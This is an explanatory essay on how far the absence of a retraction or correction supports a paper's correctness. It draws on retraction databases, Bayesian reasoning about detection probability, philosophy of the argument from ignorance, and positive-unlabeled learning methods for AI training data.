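# Treating the absence of a discovered error as evidence that research is correct

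## What correction records contain

Researchers constantly infer, usually without saying so, that a paper is probably right because nobody has found an error in it. They do this because nobody has time to recheck every result they rely on. The strength of this inference depends on whether anyone looked for errors and whether a person who found one would have left a public record of it.

Those public traces are correction records, which are notices of any kind that a published work has a problem. Journals, authors and outside readers all issue them. Most papers have none. Bradford, in *Rising Retraction Rates*, quotes Jennifer Byrne, a cancer researcher who now investigates suspect papers in her own field: "Without any flags, all of the literature looks clean." Byrne adds that this is untrue of some parts of the literature. In the same article, Ivan Oransky, who co-founded the news site Retraction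 Watch, makes a comparison with cancer screening, saying that doctors who don't screen for a disease see only the occasional late-stage case, so the disease looks much rarer than it is.

### The kinds of record

A journal or publisher retracts a paper to tell readers to stop relying on it. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) lists the usual grounds as flaws serious enough to invalidate the findings, or misconduct such as fabricated data or plagiarism. Plagiarised text can be true, so a retraction does not always mean that a claim was false. The paper normally stays online with a changed title, a watermark and a notice giving the reason. Most large publishers belong to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidelines are the de facto standard for retraction, but publishers apply them differently. The computing society ACM, for example, is a member for only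 48 of its journals and describes its own threshold for retracting as "extremely high".

For smaller flaws, the journal leaves the paper in place and attaches a correction, which might fix a mislabelled figure or a wrong dose. Many journals call this note an erratum if the publisher made the mistake and a corrigendum if the authors did. In an expression of concern, the editors warn readers that they have doubts about a paper, often while an investigation is still running. The most drastic step is removal, where the publisher takes the paper down altogether. ACM keeps its removed works in a non-public "dark archive", as Oppenlaender points out, so outsiders cannot check what is in it.

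"Withdrawal" has at least two meanings. In Oppenlaender's scheme, an author withdraws a paper before publication, and the paper never enters the academic record. On arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers (usually before peer review), an author withdraws a paper that is already public. The author posts a withdrawal notice as a new version, often with a comment giving the reason, and the earlier versions remain readable. Some of these comments identify the exact lemma that fails, which few journal notices do.

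Readers can also record criticism themselves, mainly on PubPeer, a website that anonymous founders launched in 2012 for discussing published papers. Its moderators told Yandell for *Concerns Raised Online Linger* that the great majority of comments point out a problem. The site's rules allow only "Facts, logic and publicly verifiable information", but nobody decides whether a commenter is right, and authors sometimes rebut a comment convincingly.

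The weight a PubPeer comment deserves is hard to judge. In *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles*, the blogger deevybee (2026) read the PubPeer comments on 800 papers with at least 100 citations each that publishers had retracted, removed or withdrawn between 2021 and 2025. For 58% of the papers, the first comment came before the publisher acted. But a small study of clinical journals, presented at the Peer Review Congress, found that only 7% of the comments in its sample raised issues that might require a journal to act. The two results are compatible because deevybee sampled retracted papers, while the clinical study sampled comments. A large share of retracted papers can have earlier comments even if most comments never lead to a retraction.

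### The Retraction Watch database

No single authority lists all these notices. The Retraction Watch database comes closest. The site's staff compile it largely by hand, searching scholarly databases and publishers' websites and following up reports from readers. In September 2023 Crossref, the organisation where publishers register permanent identifiers for their papers, bought the database and opened it to everyone. Each entry, according to Crossref's *Retraction Watch* documentation, gives the paper, its authors and journal, the dates of publication and of the notice, and one or more reasons from a fixed vocabulary (Oppenlaender counts 111). Each entry is also classed as a retraction, correction, expression of concern or reinstatement. Crossref has since added the records to the interface that other software uses to look up papers, so tools that already read retractions from Crossref pick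 up the new ones automatically.

Crossref's purchase of the Retraction Watch data filled a large gap in its records. Publishers can report retractions to Crossref, but many did not. EASE's *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023) reports that Crossref's own records then held 14,000 retractions and Retraction Watch's held 43,000, with about 50,000 in the two combined after removing duplicates. Crossref alone had under a third of the known total. IRIT's *Retraction Rate of the Tortured Articles*, a running tally of papers with the garbled phrases that paraphrasing software produces, carried a warning in September 2026 that some publishers still mark papers as retracted on their websites without updating the Crossref metadata. A few of those publishers therefore show a retraction rate of zero. Anyone who downloads only the metadata will mistake their retracted papers for papers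 that were never retracted.

In November 2026 Retraction Watch said its database held over 68,000 retractions. Other totals differ a lot. The Problematic Paper Screener, the tool deevybee used, lists more than 134,000 "annulled" papers, which include removals and withdrawals as well as retractions. In *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions*, Baas (2025) started with the 55,237 items in the Retraction Watch database in August 2024. Baas then dropped items that were not retractions, retractions clearly not due to any author error, papers that journals had republished, and items with no match in the citation database Scopus. This left 39,468 items, so more than a quarter of the entries were unusable for a study of retractions that might reflect on the authors.

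The database's coverage is also very uneven. Oppenlaender's ten publishers account for 49,268 entries from 1997 to early 2026, of which 93.5% are retractions, 4.7% expressions of concern and 1.6% (790) corrections. That cannot be anywhere near the number of corrections ten large publishers issued in nearly three decades. Crossref warns that its coverage of corrections and expressions of concern is less comprehensive, so milder problems are less likely to appear in the data. Hindawi alone published about a quarter of the retracted papers in Oppenlaender's set. Most of those retractions come from a single clean-up that peaked around 2023. After buying Hindawi, Wiley retracted some 11,000 of its papers.

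### How many papers journals retract

In the newest large count, *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found about 31,000 retractions among 107 million journal articles and conference papers published from 1992 to 2021, or roughly 3 in 10,000. The retracted share has doubled about every five and a half years, reaching 0.12% of papers published in 2021, or about one in 830. Venturini and colleagues assign each retraction to the year the paper came out, and they stop at 2021 because half of all retractions in the last decade took two years or more to arrive. Papers from 2025 will look cleaner than papers from 2021 for some time because journals have had less time to retract them.

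The figure for the following year is higher. Price (2025), in *Why Retractions Data Could Be A Powerful Tool For Cleaning Up Science*, quotes a *Nature* report that journals had by then retracted about 0.2% of the articles published in 2022, triple the rate of a decade earlier. Older studies found between 2 and 8 retractions per 10,000 papers, according to *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025), which attributes the spread to differences in topic, time window and how each team built its dataset. The gap between publishers is far wider. Oppenlaender finds about 4 retractions per 10,000 papers at Elsevier and 320 at Hindawi.

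On either of the recent yearly figures, at least 99.8% of papers have not been retracted, but hardly anyone who works on the subject thinks that 99.8% are sound. The same *Nature* report estimates that volunteer investigators have found flaws in hundreds of thousands of papers, several times the number in the database. Retraction Watch told the US Congress in April 2026 that retractions take too long and "do not happen as often as they should". *Retraction data are still useless* (2026), a blog post from the University of Regensburg, puts the unreliable share of the unretracted literature at anything from 40% to over 80%. Estimates that high depend heavily on what "unreliable" means, but even a small fraction of them would far exceed the retraction rate of 0.2%.

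### Flagged, unflagged, verified

Datasets built from correction records usually have a single yes/no column for whether a paper has a known problem, but papers can be in at least three states.

A flagged paper is one that appears in a correction record. Usually something is wrong with it, but commenters can be mistaken, and journals occasionally reinstate papers they had retracted (98 entries in Oppenlaender's data are reinstatements). An unflagged paper is one that does not appear in any correction record. It may be correct, or it may contain an error that nobody noticed or that somebody noticed but did not report.

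"Verified" is a much stronger word. A claim is verified if it has passed a stated check that it would probably have failed if it were wrong. For example, a calculation is verified if an independent team reruns the analysis from the raw data and gets the same number, and a proof is verified if a computer proof checker accepts every step. The claim is verified only against errors the check could have caught, so rerunning an analysis does not rule out invented raw data. Ordinary peer review seldom verifies a claim, because reviewers rarely redo the work.

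A yes/no column puts verified and unflagged papers together under "no". Statisticians call data "positive-unlabeled" when some errors are marked and everything else is unknown.

A case from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, shows why it matters to say what a check tested. In November 2026, they were about to release a report on corrections and retractions when they learned that some of its citations gave authors the wrong first names. According to the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026), the report had already been through comprehensive fact checking and citation verification, but that process did not reliably catch wrong first names. The Academies paused the release, checked every citation again and published a few days late.

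### What counts as an error

The works cited in that report were real and did support its text, so it is fair to ask whether a wrong first name is an error at all. For a librarian it is, while a reader who wants to know if the report's advice is sound can ignore it. The same question comes up for research papers, where "error" can mean several things:

- The central claim is false.
- The argument for it is invalid, whether or not the claim is true.
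- A number is wrong.
- The data are fabricated.

A paper can have any one of these faults without the others. Mathematicians often find a gap in the proof of a theorem that turns out to be true. A wrong number in a table may not affect the conclusion, and a fraudster who guesses correctly can fabricate data to support a true claim.

Every statistic about errors depends on what counts as an error. If any wrong number counts, a large share of long papers probably contain an error. The share must be smaller if only a false central claim counts, and it can't be calculated from the first figure. An error rate (π) is therefore the true share of works in a specified population that contain a specified kind of error.

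Three more measures describe how well a detector (a person or a program) finds errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers contain an error, and a detector flags 150 papers.

| | Contains an error | Error-free | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Detector does not flag it | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The error rate is 100 in 1,000 papers, or 10%. Precision is the share of the detector's flags that are real errors, 60 of 150, or 40%. Recall is the share of real errors that the detector flags, 60 of 100, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of error-free papers that it flags, 90 of 900, or 10%. People often confuse precision with the false-alarm rate. This detector flags only one error-free paper in ten, but most of its flags are wrong because error-free papers outnumber faulty ones nine to one.

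A narrower definition might count only errors that make a paper's central claim false. If 20 of the 100 errors meet that definition and the detector flagged 15 of them, the error rate drops to 2% and precision to 10%, while recall rises to 75% and the false-alarm rate to about 14%, even though the detector flagged the same 150 papers.

Unlike in the invented example, the column totals for real papers are unknown, and correction records supply very little of the missing information. At the 2021 retraction rate, about one of the example's 1,000 papers would have been retracted.

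### Who reuses the records in AI work

Correction records are free, machine-readable and full of expert judgements, which makes them attractive to people who build AI systems. Crossref reports hearing from organisations that want to build research-integrity tools on the data. Developers train classifiers using retracted papers as examples of bad research and unretracted papers as examples of good research. Benchmark builders collect papers with documented flaws, ask an AI system to find the flaws, and score its answers against the known errors. Developers can also use the records to set a reward signal, the score that a system learns to maximise during training, so that research earns a high score if no one has found fault with it. All of these uses require a label for the papers that nobody has flagged, and the easiest label is "correct".

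## When the absence of a found error is evidence

Anyone who labels an unflagged paper "correct" is arguing that if it were wrong, it would appear in a correction record by now, and that since it doesn't, it isn't wrong. The argument is valid (its form is called modus tollens), and a reader can quickly check that the paper is absent from the record if the database is complete. But the premise that a wrong paper would appear there is almost never strictly true. At best, a wrong paper would probably have been recorded by now, and how strongly a paper's absence suggests that it is correct depends on that probability.

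### Four steps to a flag

An error reaches the record only if four things happen. Someone looks at the part of the paper that contains it. That person finds the error, then reports it. Finally the report has to become a public notice, which it won't if an editor rejects or ignores it. The detection probability d is the product of the four chances:

d = P(someone looks) × P(they find it) × P(they report it) × P(the report reaches the record)

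Each chance is conditional on the paper being wrong and the earlier steps having happened, so the steps don't need to be independent. The last two steps happen at practically the same time when a reader posts on PubPeer, but they can be years apart when a reader writes privately to a journal.

Suppose a little-read paper contains an error. There is a 50% chance that someone checks the relevant part, a 40% chance that they find the error, a 30% chance that they then report it, and a 50% chance that the report leads to a notice. The chance that the error leads to a notice is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%.

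Because d is the product of four chances, it can't exceed the smallest of them. Even if readers were certain to check this paper and find the error, d would rise only to 15%, because most of them would still say nothing and editors would drop half of the reports. For d to reach 80%, the four chances would have to average about 95%. The value of d also depends on the kind of error. Readers might be very likely to catch a wrong sign in an equation but very unlikely to catch invented data in the same paper.

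### What silence does to the risk

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, turns d into the chance that an unflagged paper is wrong. A share π of papers contain an error, and a fraction 1−d of those stay unflagged, which makes π(1−d) of the total. The other 1−π are free of the error, and a fraction 1−q of them stay unflagged, where q is the chance of a false flag. The chance that an unflagged paper is wrong is the first group divided by both groups together:

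P(wrong | unflagged) = π(1−d) / [π(1−d) + (1−π)(1−q)]

Among 1,000 papers as obscure as the one above, with π = 20% and q = 0, 200 are wrong, and 6 of those end up flagged. The other 194 remain unflagged along with the 800 sound papers, so the risk that an unflagged paper is wrong is 194/994, or about 19.5%, compared with 20% before anyone consulted the record. Among 1,000 results that other researchers use heavily, with the same π and q but d at 80%, 160 of the 200 wrong ones end up flagged, and the risk for the rest is 40/840, or a little under 5%.

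| Detection probability d | Risk if unflagged, π = 20% | Risk if unflagged, π = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 19.5% | 49.2% |
| 25% | 15.8% | 42.9% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| 80% | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| 95% | 1.2% | 4.8% |

Even halving a 20% risk requires a d of about 56%. The 3% case isn't especially pessimistic. If 20% of papers were wrong and journals retracted 0.2% of papers, all of them wrong, the average chance of retraction for a wrong paper would be 1%. Corrections and public comments would raise d above 1%, but they would have to raise it a great deal to reach 56%.

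If critics flag wrong papers with probability d and correct papers with probability q, the absence of a reported error multiplies the odds that a paper is wrong by (1−d)/(1−q). The odds fall if d is greater than q and stay the same if the two are equal. In a field where critics attack correct papers more reliably than wrong ones, q exceeds d, and an unflagged paper is *more* likely to be wrong than the average paper. That is probably rare, but it is mathematically possible.

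### The argument from ignorance

Logic textbooks use the term "argument from ignorance" for concluding that something is true because nobody has shown it to be false. Since John Locke, they have mostly listed it as a fallacy. The standard example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. "This paper is right because nobody has shown it to be wrong" has the same form.

Scientists often draw conclusions from negative results, though, so the ghost argument can't be wrong because of its form alone. The psychologists Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that the textbook cases are weak arguments, not unsound ones. In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) consider a drug that has shown no toxic effects. It is reasonable to conclude that the drug is safe if it has been through a "legitimate test",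 one in which a toxic drug would have produced toxic effects. They calculate the argument's strength from the test's sensitivity (how often it catches a toxic drug), its selectivity (how often it clears a safe one) and the prior belief that the drug is toxic. For papers, these are d, 1−q and π, and their formula gives the chance that an unflagged paper is sound. On this account, the ghost argument fails because nobody has a test that would detect ghosts and because ghosts were unlikely to begin with.

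A follow-up paper, *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005), has an example that fits research even better. You ask the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and the organiser says Smith hasn't said no. If nobody has replied yet, you learn nothing from this. If everyone has replied, Smith is coming. In between, your confidence should rise with the number of replies. Philosophers call a source "epistemically closed" when it would contain the fact if the fact were true, as a railway timetable lists every stop. The picnic example shows that closure comes in degrees. A correction record resembles the case where most of the staff haven't replied, so the absence of a correction is only weak evidence that a paper is correct.

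Hahn and colleagues also asked 72 students to rate arguments of this kind from 0 to 10. The students gave 6.2 to the inference that a book is on the library shelf because the catalogue doesn't list it as missing, and 4.0 to the inference that it is missing because the catalogue doesn't list it as on the shelf. The ratings reflect intuitions, which could be wrong, but they suggest that not everyone sees the ghost argument's form as a mistake.

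Some philosophers object that the real fault this misses is shifting the burden of proof. Someone who claims that ghosts exist owes a reason, and saying "nobody has disproved it" leaves the other side to make the case against them. Hahn and colleagues answer that the objection assumes what it should explain, because negative evidence is sometimes a good reason, and a speaker who gives a good reason hasn't shifted the burden. Their reply seems right about what to believe, but burdens of proof can still matter for other purposes. For example, a journal may reasonably require authors to supply evidence even when readers have found no errors. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* makes the related argument that some arguments from ignorance are good even where closure fails.

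### Hearing about it by now

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg's essay *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) examines how people who rely on others for news make the same inference. You believe that the New York Yankees haven't moved to Connecticut, though no newspaper has told you so, because the papers would have covered a move widely.

Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, sets out the five conditions under which Goldberg thinks such a belief can amount to knowledge:

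- Some source is disposed to report on matters of this kind.
- The source reliably uncovers and publicises them.
- Enough time has passed for it to do so.
- The reader has come across no report.
- The reader would have come across a report if there had been one.

The first two cover roughly the same ground as the four steps to a flag. The last adds a step for the reader, and a reader who checks only Crossref's incomplete metadata can fail it even if the earlier steps worked. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, point out that news often passes through a chain of sources, from a reporter in the field to a global agency to a national one. The inference works only if every source in the chain would pass the news on.

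People are bad at noticing which topics their sources cover. In a commentary in the Illinois Times, Goldberg describes a friend who flatly denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, because he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but the decline got little news coverage. Bayruns García invents a harsher case, in which a white factory worker in 1980s Detroit dismisses a colleague's account of police mistreating Black drivers because the local paper hasn't reported it. His reasoning has the same form as the Yankees inference, but he is wrong to assume that the newspaper would have found and printed the story.

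This kind of coverage may extend to science. In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Levy (2026) argues that lay people can dismiss an objection to established science without seeing experts rebut it, because a good objection would have been dealt with by now. Levy is answering Hrishikesh Joshi, who holds that trust in experts requires them to respond publicly even to poor objections. Levy's argument requires that experts would have addressed the objection if it deserved it, that they would have changed their minds if it was good enough, and that the public would have heard about the change.

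The third requirement limits the argument severely, as Levy accepts. A viewer who finds a video redating the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini can't dismiss it this way, because newspapers wouldn't have rushed to report a change in expert opinion about the date. The same goes for a small revision to the estimated warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Levy thinks the inference still holds where it matters most, for the broad outlines of science that guide public policy. That may be so, but a typical research paper is much closer to the Santorini case. Specialists are better placed because they don't depend on newspapers, but they too need somebody in the field to have checked the result and said so.

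### Someone must have looked

Failing to find evidence for a hypothesis is evidence against it if that evidence is more likely to turn up when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) proves this, so the usual retort, "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", is false if taken literally. If bears leave tracks, then finding no tracks in the snow around a cabin makes a visit from a bear less likely. For papers, the condition is that d is greater than q.

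Stephens adds that seeing no bear tracks is worthless as evidence if you never look at the snow, because you would see none whether or not a bear came. It is also worthless if a friend who shares your cabin covers up bear tracks. A journal that quietly replaced faulty articles without issuing notices would be hiding errors in the same way.

The philosopher of science Elliott Sober reads the slogan more charitably, as a claim that absence of evidence is usually very *weak* evidence of absence. His example is a fossil midway in form between two living species. Finding one supports the hypothesis that the species share an ancestor, so failing to find one must count a little against it. In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a reply to Sober, Strevens (2008) argues that the difficulty is agreeing on how much the missing fossil counts against common ancestry, since everyone can agree that it does.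 The amount depends on the chance that an expedition would have found a fossil if the creature had existed, and scientists disagree about how the animal lived, how often it fossilised and where its remains ended up.

Two researchers can likewise agree that silence about a paper counts in its favour but disagree about d. If one puts d at 3% and the other at 80%, they get risks of 19.5% and 5%, and the silence can't show which of them is right. Strevens notes that anyone who admits only objective evidence must conclude that no amount of fruitless searching counts scientifically against something's existence, unless the search covers the whole space. Strevens offers this as an interpretation of the slogan and suspects that it goes too far. It probably does for research errors, since people can measure how often a particular kind of check catches a particular kind of mistake. Without such a measurement,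 any figure for d is a guess.

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Matthew Brewer objects from the opposite direction, arguing against the view that absence counts as evidence only when researchers strongly expected to find something. Scientists who study the deep past rarely have such expectations, but they appeal to missing evidence anyway. Brewer thinks they are entitled to, because doing so gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. The Bayesian argument survives this objection because the risk drops whenever d exceeds q, and a high d is needed only for a large drop. Brewer's point does suggest that when finding no error is only weak evidence, a researcher can sensibly adopt the result as a working assumption and then test it.

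Medicine has the best-documented cases of people giving too much weight to a failure to find something. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a note in the *BMJ*, Altman and Bland (1995) complain that doctors call a trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between treatments, as if it had shown that there was none. One trial compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although the researchers' own calculation called for 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference the researchers considered worthwhile. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

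That 5% is about how often a trial of two identical treatments would produce a "significant" difference at the conventional threshold. The counterparts of d and q were therefore practically equal, so the negative result was almost no evidence about whether the worthwhile difference existed. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five reached significance, yet the combined data showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Doctors were slow to recognize the treatment's value because so many of the individual trials had seemed to show no benefit.

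### Does age make a result safer?

Researchers tend to trust a result more if it has been around for twenty years. Goldberg's third condition partly supports this, because a source needs time to discover and report things. Retractions are slow, so the absence of a reported error in a month-old paper is very weak evidence that the paper is correct.

However, the passage of time alone doesn't make a paper more likely to be correct. Suppose a wrong paper has a 10% chance of being flagged each year that people use it. After ten years of use, the chance d that an error would have been flagged is 65%. If none has been, a starting risk of 20% that the paper is wrong has fallen to 8%. If people instead use the paper for two years and then forget it, d stays at 19% and the risk stays just under 17%, even when the paper is fifty years old. Age can even make checking harder, as raw data go missing and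 authors retire. An old result deserves extra trust if people have kept using it in ways that would have failed if it were false, and its publication date is at most a rough hint that they have.

### Surviving a test and never taking one

John Stuart Mill wrote that people can have "rational assurance of being right" only where others are completely free to contradict them, though Levy notes that Mill had morals, religion and politics in mind more than science. Freedom to object makes the four steps possible but doesn't ensure that they happen. A paper that anyone is free to challenge will still go unchallenged if nobody reads it.

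In the 1930s, Karl Popper argued that a theory deserves credit only if it has survived severe tests, which are serious attempts to refute it that would probably succeed if it were false. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo later made the idea more exact by arguing that data support a claim if they agree with it *and* the procedure that produced them would very probably have given a worse fit had the claim been false. An unread paper meets the first condition, in the sense that no known finding contradicts it, but fails the second completely. A claim too vague for any result to count against it also meets only the first. A verified claim has passed a severe test for the errors that the check could catch.

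Many weak checks can add up to a severe one. If ten readers check independently and each has a 20% chance of exposing an error, there is about an 89% chance that at least one will. If all ten accept the same doubtful step without checking it, the chance stays close to 20%. How readers used a result therefore matters as well as how many there were.

Mayo and the Bayesians disagree about π. Imagine 100 candidate drugs, of which 95 don't work, and a test that catches 80% of the duds and never rejects a good drug. It removes 76 duds, leaving 19 duds and 5 drugs that work. A Bayesian says that any given survivor is probably useless, at odds of almost four to one. Mayo replies to examples like this that the proportion of duds is a fact about the pool, not evidence of how well anyone has tested this particular drug. That is a fair position for a scientist assessing one claim. But someone who has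 to label thousands of unflagged papers is judging a pool, and can't ignore how many of them were wrong at the start.

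## Correction records as positive-unlabeled data

Since the early 2000s, machine-learning researchers have studied how to judge a pool in which only some of the bad cases are marked, under the name positive-unlabeled learning. "Positive" is used as in a medical test, so here a positive is a paper that contains an error. Data like this arise when people record only what they find. In their survey of the field, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) give the example of medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but not the ones a patient doesn't have.

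The usual notation comes from *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008). For each paper, x is everything a computer can observe about it, such as its field, journal, age and wording. The paper's true state, y, is 1 if it contains an error of the kind in question and 0 if it doesn't. The label s is 1 if the paper has been flagged and 0 if it hasn't. A dataset of papers contains x and s, but not y. The simplest version of the model has no false flags (q = 0), so y must be 1 when s = 1, but it can be either 0 or 1 when s = 0.

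Developers who label every unflagged paper "correct" are setting y equal to s. Bekker and Davis call this the most naive assumption, but say that people often make it because it lets them use standard methods. For example, *Pub-Guard-LLM* (2025), which describes a system for spotting papers at risk of retraction, introduces a benchmark of 12,192 biomedical articles with a yes/no column for retraction and calls the "no" articles "legitimate".

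### If every error is equally likely to surface

Copying s does less harm than one might expect, provided the detection probability d is the same for every wrong paper. Elkan and Noto call this the "selected completely at random" assumption. With no false flags, a paper with features x has a flag only if it is wrong and someone has caught it:

P(s=1 | x) = P(y=1 | x) × P(s=1 | y=1, x) = d × P(y=1 | x)

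The last step replaces the second factor with d because, under the assumption, that factor doesn't depend on x. The proof is only two lines long. Several earlier papers had relied on the assumption, but Elkan and Noto say that nobody had published the result before.

A classifier trained on flags therefore estimates each paper's risk multiplied by d. It ranks papers correctly, because multiplying every risk by the same number preserves their order, but its risk estimates are far too low. If d is 3%, a paper with a 60% chance of being wrong gets a score of 1.8%, and no paper can score above 3%. An editor who investigates only papers that score above 50% would therefore investigate none. To find the papers with more than a 50% chance of being wrong, the editor would need a cut-off of half of d, or 1.5%.

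Dividing the score by d recovers the true risk. If g is the classifier's score, the risk for a paper that is known to be unflagged is slightly lower:

P(y=1 | s=0, x) = [(1−d)/d] × [g/(1−g)]

This is the Bayes formula from the previous section with q = 0 and π replaced by the error rate among papers with features x. For the paper that scored 1.8%, it gives a 59.3% probability of being wrong. Elkan and Noto also use the formula to train a second classifier, entering each unflagged example twice. This paper would be entered as wrong with a weight of 0.593 and as sound with a weight of 0.407.

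All of this requires a value for d. Elkan and Noto estimate it by holding back some of the flagged cases during training, scoring them with the finished classifier and averaging the scores. A flagged case is certainly positive, so its true risk is 1 and its score should equal d. They tried this on artificial data with 500 positives and 1,000 negatives, with 20% of the positives labelled, and estimated d at 0.193 from only 20 held-back cases. The method works only if the scores behave like real probabilities. Logistic regression usually produces such scores, but several other common methods need an extra adjustment.

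The weak point is the step that sets the true risk of a flagged case to 1. We know that a retracted paper is wrong (still assuming no false flags) because a journal retracted it. But the classifier uses only x, and a paper's field, journal and wording rarely make an error certain. Bekker and Davis note that the method needs positives and negatives that don't overlap, which they think unlikely in practice. Suppose flagged papers have an average risk of 40% based on their features alone. The estimate of d is then 0.4 times its true value, and since π is the flagged share of papers divided by d, the estimate of π is 2.5 times its true value.

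One group of papers that certainly contain an error is enough to estimate d. Suppose 20 people each answer a question with a whole number and a paper reports their average as 3.47. That can't be right, because the average of 20 whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.05. If the error of interest is any wrong number, every paper with an impossible average contains one, so the share of those papers with a flag estimates d. But that estimate applies to the rest of the literature only if d is constant, which is doubtful because an impossible average is unusually easy to spot.

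### When d varies, the ranking can reverse

A constant d is implausible for research papers, because more people read prominent papers and papers with shared data are easier to check. The invented example below has four groups of 1,000 papers each. It assumes that prominent papers and papers with shared data are less likely to be wrong, which may not be true of real papers.

| Group | Truly wrong | Detection probability d | Flagged | Risk if d were constant |
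|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent, data shared | 50 (5%) | 40% | 20 | 35.7% |
| Prominent, data not shared | 100 (10%) | 10% | 10 | 17.9% |
| Obscure, data shared | 200 (20%) | 4% | 8 | 14.3% |
| Obscure, data not shared | 400 (40%) | 1% | 4 | 7.1% |

A classifier trained on these flags ranks the four groups in reverse order of risk. The safest papers look the riskiest because readers catch a larger share of their errors. Dividing by the average d doesn't correct this. Readers caught 42 of the 750 wrong papers, so the average d is 5.6%. Dividing each group's flagged share by 5.6% gives the last column, where the estimated risk for the safest group is seven times its true value. A larger dataset would make the estimates more precise but leave the order wrong.

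The order can stay correct under some kinds of variation in d. Bekker and Davis describe a model in which d rises with risk, so that the more obviously wrong a paper looks, the more likely someone is to flag it. A classifier trained on flags then still ranks papers correctly, although dividing its output by a single d no longer gives the right risks. This model might be roughly true of papers with similar readers, but it fails in the table because hardly anyone checks the riskiest papers.

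*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) presents a check on whether d is constant, which would be useful because methods for a varying d take more computation. But no such check can work from x and s alone. The flags in the table, for example, fit a constant d of 100% with error rates of 2%, 1%, 0.8% and 0.4%. Any pattern of flags fits a constant d in this way, so a test also needs an assumption about what errors look like.

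### Giving hard-won flags more weight

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, proposed a model in which the probability of detecting a wrong paper is a function d(x) of its features x. They call this function the propensity score. They call the model "selected at random", which is confusing because the detection probability is deliberately not uniform. The name means that among wrong papers with the same features, chance decides which ones get flagged.

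If d(x) is known, we can correct for undiscovered errors by counting each flagged paper as 1/d(x) wrong papers, all but one of them unflagged. A flag in the first group of the table counts as 2.5 wrong papers, and a flag in the last group counts as 100. Weighting the flags this way gives 50, 100, 200 and 400 wrong papers in the four groups, which are the true numbers. To train a classifier, Bekker and colleagues count each flagged example as a positive with weight 1/d(x). They also add it as a negative example with the negative weight 1 − 1/d(x), which cancels the unflagged errors that were counted as sound papers. They prove that the resulting measure of the classifier's mistakes is right on average if d(x) is correct.

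The estimate is right only on average, and any single estimate can be far off when d is small. More than half of the estimated total of 750 comes from the four flags in the last group, and one more retraction there would add 100 papers. A wrong value of d(x) can also distort the estimate. Setting d in the last group at 0.5% instead of 1% would raise that group's count from 400 wrong papers to 800. If readers never detect some kind of error, d(x) is zero and no weight can recover those papers, because there are no flags to multiply.

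### One flag rate, two literatures

In practice, nobody knows d(x), and the flags can't reveal it. Imagine two literatures of 100,000 papers each:

| | Literature A | Literature B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate π | 5% | 50% |
| Detection probability d | 2% | 0.2% |
| Wrong papers | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Flagged papers | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong but unflagged | 4,900 | 49,900 |
| Risk for an unflagged paper | 4.9% | 50% |

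A and B both have one flag per 1,000 papers, close to the actual retraction rate for papers published in 2021. Their correction records look the same, even though an unflagged paper is about ten times as likely to be wrong in B as in A. More papers would not distinguish them, because with ten million papers instead of 100,000, both would have 10,000 flags. In statistical terms, π is not identifiable, meaning that different values of π predict exactly the same data. If there are no false flags, every flagged paper is wrong, so the record shows only that π is at least 0.1%.

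Adding features to the model doesn't solve this. Weng and Engelhard point out in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) that the risk and the detection probability enter the calculation only as a product. You can multiply one by ten and divide the other by ten without changing the fit, as long as neither goes above 100%. The prominent papers with shared data in the earlier table had a 5% error rate and a 40% chance of detection, but a 40% error rate and a 5% chance of detection would give the same 20 flags.

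The way a dataset is assembled can make π harder to estimate. Developers often collect retracted papers and then add a chosen number of unretracted ones for comparison, as Fletcher and Stevenson (2025) did for *Predicting retracted research*. That choice sets the flagged share of the dataset, so anyone estimating π also needs the true flag rate from another source. Other datasets draw flagged and unflagged papers from a single sample. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) shows that methods designed for a separate sample of the whole population give biased results on these datasets, because removing the flagged cases lowers the error rate among the rest. In literature A the rate only drops from 5% to 4.9%, but the drop is much larger when d is high.

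### What can break the tie

Knowing either π or d is enough to calculate the other, because their product equals the flag rate. The most direct way to estimate π is an audit, in which specialists check a random sample of papers. Bekker and Davis also mention earlier studies of the same population as a source. To estimate d, someone can collect a list of wrong papers without looking at the correction record, then find what fraction have a flag.

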